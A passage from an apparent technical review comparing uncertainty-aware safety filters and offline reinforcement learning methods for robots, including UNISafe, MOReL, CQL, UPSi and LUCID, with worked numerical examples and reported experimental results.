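Cao and Bansal compared UNISafe with their own filter, and several of their choices may have put UNISafe at a disadvantage. They used the same filter margin for every method, 0.15 for the simulated arm and 0.2 for the real one, whereas Seo and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.05 for UNISafe in their arm experiments. Safety values from separately trained filters are not on exactly the same scale, but a higher margin generally causes more interventions and could have contributed to the stalling. Cao and Bansal do not report how many predictors their version of UNISafe used or which error levels set its threshold.

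The choice of tests also matters, because a slippery floor, a changed time step and delayed images all create a gap between prediction and observation, which is what Cao and Bansal's filter measures. Seo and colleagues state that UNISafe assumes no unknown disturbances during operation, so the slippery patch lies outside the conditions they designed it for. But robots will meet such disturbances in practice, and the test shows that UNISafe may give no warning when they do.

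Disagreement can stay low while the model is wrong because of the inputs the predictors receive, so this finding depends little on these choices. Berger and colleagues, who had no competing filter to promote, found a similar separation between disagreement and error. Cao and Bansal also report results that favour UNISafe, including its low failure rate with the globe and its success with forceful throws.

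The stalling is harder to judge because how often it happens depends on the threshold, the filter margin and the task policy. But it does not come only from Cao and Bansal's implementation, since UNISafe also caused many timeouts in Seo and colleagues' own block experiments.

Seo and colleagues withheld a type of hazard from the training data in their test with the forbidden rectangle, but Cao and Bansal ran no such test. For a hazard like this, a filter that treats high disagreement as a failure could stop the car in time, while Cao and Bansal's filter, like ACoFi, might react too late.

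## How does forbidding unfamiliar states compare with other forms of caution?

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) put unfamiliar regions of a learned model off limits several years before UNISafe. It did so for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. Other methods allow unfamiliar states but treat them more cautiously, for example by predicting a wider range of outcomes or subtracting a penalty from the reward.

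### MOReL's absorbing state

MOReL has four steps:

1. Learn a model of the dynamics from the recordings.
2. Sort every pair of state and action into known and unknown. A pair is known only if the designer can guarantee that the model's probability for any outcome is within α of the true one.
3. Add an absorbing state called HALT, which the agent can never leave. Every unknown pair leads there, and each step in it costs κ.
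4. Train a policy to collect as much reward as possible in this modified model.

Nobody can give the guarantee in step 2 for a neural network, so Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and called a state-action pair unknown if any two of them predicted next states further apart than a tuned threshold. UNISafe also compares disagreement within an ensemble to a threshold, and Seo and colleagues name this line of work as an inspiration. Older algorithms such as R-MAX also divided the world into known and unknown parts, but they did so to encourage exploration. R-MAX gives unknown states the highest possible reward so that the agent seeks them out.

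Kidambi and colleagues prove that the modified model does not overstate a policy's return (its discounted sum of rewards) by much. If rewards lie between −R and R, κ = R, and the model has the right starting states, then

return in the modified model ≤ true return + 2γRα/(1 − γ)²

The last term can be large. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, it is 198, while every possible return lies between −100 and 100. Reducing α to 0.0001 lowers it to about 2. The theorem also concerns only the average return, so it does not rule out accidents. A policy that returns 100 in nine runs out of ten and crashes in the tenth, returning −100, averages 80 and would satisfy a guarantee of 80.

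A theoretical result about MOReL supports forbidding unfamiliar states outright. The return MOReL loses depends on how soon the best policy would enter those states, and Kidambi and colleagues prove that no method limited to the same recorded data can do much better in the worst case.

HALT and UNISafe's minimum over time both make a single unfamiliar step count forever. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, enters unknown territory after k steps and then pays κ per step. Its return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is

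1 − (1 + κ)γᵏ

This is the same expression as the discounted safety value of a robot with a margin of 1 that is k steps from an uncertainty failure. However, a safety filter compares the value with zero, whereas MOReL compares it with the returns of other policies. If the only familiar alternative gives no reward, then with κ = 1 and γ = 0.99 the MOReL agent takes the route into unknown territory whenever the boundary is more than 68 steps away. If the route gives a reward of 10 per step, with the same κ, 10 steps are enough. In the undiscounted safety Bellman equation, the route's value is −κ at any distance, and no earlier reward can raise it.

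*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a later variant that ends the imagined rollout in unknown regions, with zero reward from then on. Zero reward alone deters an agent only if it could otherwise have received positive reward. An agent that receives a reward of −1 per step for energy use would benefit from ending the rollout early. In a safety filter, a margin of zero would count as safe, so unknown regions need a negative margin.

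### Gaussian processes and worst-case disturbances

Reachability analysis had its own way of handling missing data before latent world models. Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues (2014), in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, start from approximate equations for a robot and learn the remaining error d from measurements. A Gaussian process predicts a mean and a standard deviation for d in every state, and the standard deviation grows with distance from the data. The designer takes a range of a few standard deviations around the mean and assumes that the worst error in that range will occur:

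V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ min_d V(s′) }

where s′ is the next state after action a and error d.

This method limits what may happen next instead of forbidding unfamiliar states outright. Suppose a drone enters air it has never measured, and the Gaussian process allows for a drop of up to 0.4 m before the drone can recover. The drone is safe at a height of 2 m but not at 0.3 m. UNISafe would forbid both states if the uncertainty exceeded ε, because its threshold does not depend on how much room the drone has for error.

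Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2018) extended the method in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* and tested it on a quadrotor. Their framework checks the learned range against new measurements during flight, and the safety controller takes over earlier when the two disagree. Seo and colleagues list this work among methods that address aleatoric uncertainty, but that is only partly right because a Gaussian process's range also reflects epistemic uncertainty, widening where data are missing.

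Like classical reachability analysis, the method needs equations for the system's dynamics, though these can be approximate, and few enough variables to compute on a grid. A range of possible errors is also hard to define in a learned latent space, where the states for a standing tower and a fallen one can be close together.

### Staying where the data are dense

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, constrain how common the robot's future states and actions are in the training data. Let p(s, a) be the density of the data at a pair of state and action. With the signs used here and no discount, their function satisfies

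G(s, a) = min{ log p(s, a), maxₐ′ G(s′, a′) }

This is the safety Bellman equation with log density in place of the margin. If G is above some level, the robot can keep the log density of its data above that level forever. G therefore gives early warning, which a one-step density check does not.

Density and disagreement can lead to different decisions. Suppose a robot stands still in most recordings and makes a simple movement in only a few. The movement has low density, but the members of an ensemble may still predict it well and agree, so UNISafe would allow it. Density also doesn't measure danger. If half the recordings end with a fallen tower, fallen towers are common in the data, and G alone would lead the robot to treat them as good states to stay in.

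Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) avoid that problem in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* by using only safe demonstrations. They learn a latent space from images and a barrier function that is positive on latent states like those in the demonstrations. Their filter changes the proposed action only as much as needed to satisfy the barrier condition, whereas UNISafe replaces the whole action. Because the barrier function depends only on the latent state, it would accept a hallucinated jump to a familiar one.

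Both methods treat all departures from the data alike, and they need no failure labels if the demonstrations are safe. SafeOnly, the UNISafe variant that learned only from successes, follows the same principle.

### Penalties that reward can outweigh

A softer method leaves unfamiliar transitions open and subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r′ = r − λu

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL, which sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown, with MOPO, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward.

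Suppose an arm can free a block in two ways, each of which earns a reward of 10 for success. One is a sudden yank that no recording covers, with an uncertainty of 1.1. The other is a careful movement of 20 familiar steps, each with an uncertainty of 0.1. If a penalty subtracts λ times the total uncertainty, then with λ = 0.5 the yank scores 10 − 0.55 = 9.45 and the careful movement scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the arm chooses the yank. Raising λ does not help, because the penalty is 1.1λ for the yank and 2λ for the careful movement. A hard limit of ε = 0.5 on the uncertainty of each step excludes the yank and allows the careful movement.

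Even when the familiar route is short, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for entering an unfamiliar state. UNISafe's score cannot exceed 1.61 with five predictors, so at λ = 0.5 one unfamiliar step reduces the agent's return by at most 0.80. The DreamerV3 task policy in the block experiment received a reward of 10 for success. On that scale, an agent would accept an unfamiliar step that raised its chance of success by 10 percentage points.

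A soft penalty also has an advantage, because it grows gradually with uncertainty. A hard limit at 0.5 allows a state with uncertainty 0.49 and forbids one with 0.51, yet makes no distinction between 0.1 and 0.49. If the ensemble slightly overestimates the uncertainty of a harmless action, a soft penalty lowers the reward a little, but a hard limit can block the only route to the goal.

Kidambi and colleagues report that MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO averaged 37 on a benchmark of 12 offline datasets, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MOPO did better on all four datasets for a simulated cheetah and worse on the eight for a simulated hopper and walker. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, and the benchmark measures reward, so these scores are only indirect evidence about safety.

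Seo and colleagues tested a soft penalty in their simulated block task. They trained a task policy with LOMPO, an algorithm by Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021) that learns inside a latent world model and penalises uncertainty. They used UNISafe's divergence as the uncertainty score, with λ = 0.5, then ran the policy with and without UNISafe as a filter:

| Blocks | Filter | Successes | Failures | Timeouts | Actions overridden |
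|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 36% | 63% | 1% | 0% |
| Standard | UNISafe | 41% | 26% | 33% | 60% |
| Varied | None | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Varied | UNISafe | 41% | 36% | 23% | 42% |

A policy trained without the penalty did nothing meaningful, but the penalty still left far more failures than the hard limit did. On the standard blocks, most of the failures that the hard limit avoided became timeouts, while on the varied blocks most became successes.

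Seo and colleagues conclude that a soft penalty is not enough for safety. They tried only one value of λ, so a better-tuned penalty might have reduced the gap. The LOMPO policy also had a harder problem than the filter, because it had to learn the whole task from recordings.

*WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) uses an even milder form of caution, giving uncertain imagined transitions less weight when training the agent. This reduces the damage that one hallucination can do, but it does not mark the transition as bad. If a safety filter used this method and every transition into some region had a low weight, the value there would depend mostly on how the network generalised from other states.

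### Why conservative losses move the boundary

Another family of methods does not measure uncertainty at all. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), adds a term to the training loss that lowers the values of actions missing from the recordings:

α( log Σₐ exp Q(z, a) − average of Q(z, a) over recorded actions )

The first part pushes down high values for any action, and the second pushes the values of recorded actions back up. COMBO, by Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), applies the same idea to a mixture of recorded and imagined transitions.

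This works for ordinary reinforcement learning because the agent only needs to know which action is best. If a mistake adds 0.2 to every value, the agent still makes the same choices. In a safety filter, the same mistake moves the boundary of the safe set, because the boundary lies where the value is zero.

A small example gives the size of the effect. Suppose the recordings take action A in 90% of visits to a state and action B in 10%, and both actions have a true safety value of 0.2. Let the training loss be half the squared error, averaged over the recorded actions, plus the conservative term with α = 0.1. The loss is lowest when each value is

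Q(a) = true value − α( softmax share of a / recorded share of a − 1 )

where the softmax share is exp Q(a) divided by the sum over both actions. Solving for both values gives about 0.23 for A and −0.11 for B. Action B is safe, but the filter would reject it merely because it is rare. If both true values were −0.02 instead, A would end up at about +0.01, and the filter would accept an unsafe action because it is common.

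Seo and colleagues recognised this bias and used held-out data to choose the value threshold that best separated safe from unsafe states. A single threshold cannot fully correct the bias, because the bias varies with how often each action appears in the data. UNISafe avoids the bias by putting the penalty into the margin, so a transition below the uncertainty threshold keeps its ordinary margin, however rare it is.

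In the block task, 41% of runs failed without a filter, 41% with COMBO, 33% with CQL, 30% with LatentSafe and 20% with UNISafe. COMBO overrode 55% of actions without lowering the failure rate, while CQL overrode only 2%. Seo and colleagues describe filtering with conservative losses alone as overly conservative, which fits COMBO but not CQL. The gap between CQL and LatentSafe is small enough to be due to chance. Unlike UNISafe, CQL learned from recorded transitions without imagined rollouts, so its result does not isolate the effect of the conservative loss.

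### Uncertainty limits inside a planner

*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MUARL, a method that falls between a soft penalty and a hard limit. MUARL adds an uncertainty estimate to TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans with a learned world model. Its dynamics network estimates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in one pass, so it needs no ensemble. The planner samples many action sequences and penalises those that exceed a limit on predicted safety cost or on uncertainty.

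The weights of these penalties, called Lagrangian multipliers, adapt, usually by rising while plans exceed the limit and falling while they stay below it. Suppose an unfamiliar shortcut earns an extra reward of 1 and exceeds the uncertainty limit by 0.6, and the multiplier starts at 0.5. The penalty is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is less than the reward, so the planner takes the shortcut. If each violation raises the multiplier by 0.3, the planner takes the shortcut four times before the penalty, now 1.02, exceeds the reward. These violations may never happen in reality if the multiplier adapts during imagined planning, but if it adapts only after real steps, the robot takes the shortcut four times.

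MUARL detected unfamiliar situations better than stochastic ensembles and density models in a driving task, and had lower safety costs than the baselines in simulated navigation. These results suggest a single network could replace UNISafe's ensemble, but a good detector does not by itself provide a fallback policy or a safe set.

Before each action, a predictive safety filter looks for a backup plan that keeps the robot within its constraints and ends somewhere safe. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) presents UPSi, which uses a probabilistic ensemble to predict where such plans lead. UPSi calculates the set of states that the robot might reach, allowing for growing uncertainty and model error. It also limits uncertainty explicitly so that the planner cannot exploit the model where it is unreliable. A moderately uncertain step therefore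 needs a larger safety margin, as with a Gaussian process, and a very uncertain one is forbidden, as in UNISafe.

In UPSi, the ensemble that measures uncertainty also makes the predictions. This avoids a weakness of UNISafe, whose small networks may agree where the separate world model is wrong. UPSi made exploration substantially safer than earlier predictive filters with neural networks did, and its task performance stayed close to that of a standard algorithm without a filter. However, searching for a plan at every step takes more computation than looking up a learned value. Extending the method to camera images would also require tracking reachable sets through a latent space, which is similar to what Nath and colleagues do with their calibrated tubes.

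In *Dyna-style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and Solowjow (2026) learn the filter instead of solving for a plan each time. Like UNISafe, their filter avoids both failures and regions of high uncertainty. But the agent keeps collecting data and improving its model, so the region the filter allows can grow during training.

### LUCID adds a plausible worst case

Seo and Bajcsy, who co-wrote UNISafe, have since combined its hard limit with a worst-case analysis in LUCID (October 2026). LUCID keeps the uncertainty penalty in the margin and changes how the filter treats familiar transitions whose outcome varies.

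Suppose an action has plenty of recordings, and the world model predicts a next state with a value of 1 in 90% of cases and −1 in the other 10%. The predictors agree about these odds, so there is no uncertainty failure. UNISafe averages the two outcomes and gets 0.8, which looks safe. LUCID lets an imaginary opponent change the odds within limits before the filter takes the average:

V(z) = min{ ℓ̃, maxₐ min_p E_p[V(z′)] }

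Here ℓ̃ is the margin with the uncertainty penalty, p is the opponent's chosen distribution over next states, and E_p is the average under p.

The opponent's distribution must stay within a set Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution departs from another) of the world model's prediction. It must also put nearly all its probability on latent states that resemble the training data. In the example, with a divergence limit of 0.6, the opponent can raise the probability of the bad outcome from 10% to about 54%. The average falls to about −0.08, so the filter rejects the action.

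Seo and Bajcsy set the limits in both UNISafe and LUCID by conformal calibration, using the highest score in each held-out trajectory. An outlier among these scores would make UNISafe's filter more permissive, but it makes LUCID's more cautious because it gives the opponent more freedom.

#### Two uses of unfamiliarity

The uncertainty penalty and the opponent protect against different errors. In the hallucinated jump out of the forbidden rectangle, the world model confidently predicts open ground. Every distribution close to that prediction also ends on open ground, so the opponent has no bad outcome to choose. The penalty catches this error because the recordings contain no such transition. With an egg that sometimes sticks to a spatula, the recordings cover both outcomes and the ensemble agrees. The penalty therefore does nothing, but the opponent can choose the bad outcome.

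LUCID checks for unfamiliarity twice. The penalty keeps the robot from relying on imaginary escapes, and the limit on next states keeps the opponent from creating imaginary failures. In the experiment with a car whose steering sometimes reverses, the filter classified 38% of safe states as unsafe without the second check, compared with 4% for the full method.

Seo and Bajcsy prove that if the true dynamics always lie within the opponent's limits, the exact robust value never overestimates a policy's safety. In practice, the opponent is a neural network that is penalized for exceeding its limits, so it may miss the worst plausible outcome or find an implausible one. By design, it also steers imagined rollouts away from the kind of trajectories the calibration covers.

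#### Results in simulation and with real eggs

Seo and Bajcsy compared LUCID with a nominal filter, which averages over the predicted outcomes. With the reversing car, the nominal filter accepted 13% of unsafe states and LUCID accepted 5%. When random pushes disturbed the car's position instead, the nominal filter accepted 34% and LUCID 7%. Taking the worst of ten sampled outcomes was a simpler remedy, but with the random pushes it rejected 16% of safe states, while LUCID rejected 2%.

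In a simulated task, an arm had to tilt one block so that a second block slid onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied, and the robot was not given their values. Over 2,000 runs with a DreamerV3 task policy, failures fell from 54% with the nominal filter to 19% with LUCID, and successes rose from 45% to 73%. When the opponent could also choose unfamiliar states, the filter was so pessimistic that no run succeeded.

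In a second, less favourable test, Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 settings of the block's physical properties. LUCID kept 77 of the 100 free of failure in all 20 settings, compared with 11 for the nominal filter. Overall, failures fell from 40% to 11%, but successes rose only from 31% to 34%. More than half of the replays with LUCID ended in neither success nor failure, perhaps because a replayed sequence cannot adapt after an intervention.

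In a hardware test, a robot arm slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, and the egg could fall or land upside down. Seo and Bajcsy varied the friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with one of two kinds of tape. They trained the world model on 900 remotely controlled trajectories and calibrated the opponent's limits on 50 more. They then replayed 20 successful and 30 failed sequences on all three surfaces with each filter. They report that failures fell from 44% to 13%. The 44% most likely belongs to the nominal filter, the only other filter in the test. If the percentages cover all 150 replays with each filter, failures fell from about 66 to about 20.

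The nominal filter appears to have used UNISafe's penalty too, because Seo and Bajcsy trained their filters with the UNISafe procedure. If so, the improvement measures what the opponent adds to a filter that already forbids unfamiliar transitions. No experiment removed the penalty from LUCID, so the results don't show how many failures the penalty still prevents once the opponent is added.

Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the opponent cannot find outcomes the world model has not learned to represent. The slippery patch that UNISafe's penalty missed in Cao and Bansal's experiment is probably such a case. The world model's distribution there describes a car at normal speed, so nothing in it would lead the opponent to a faster one.
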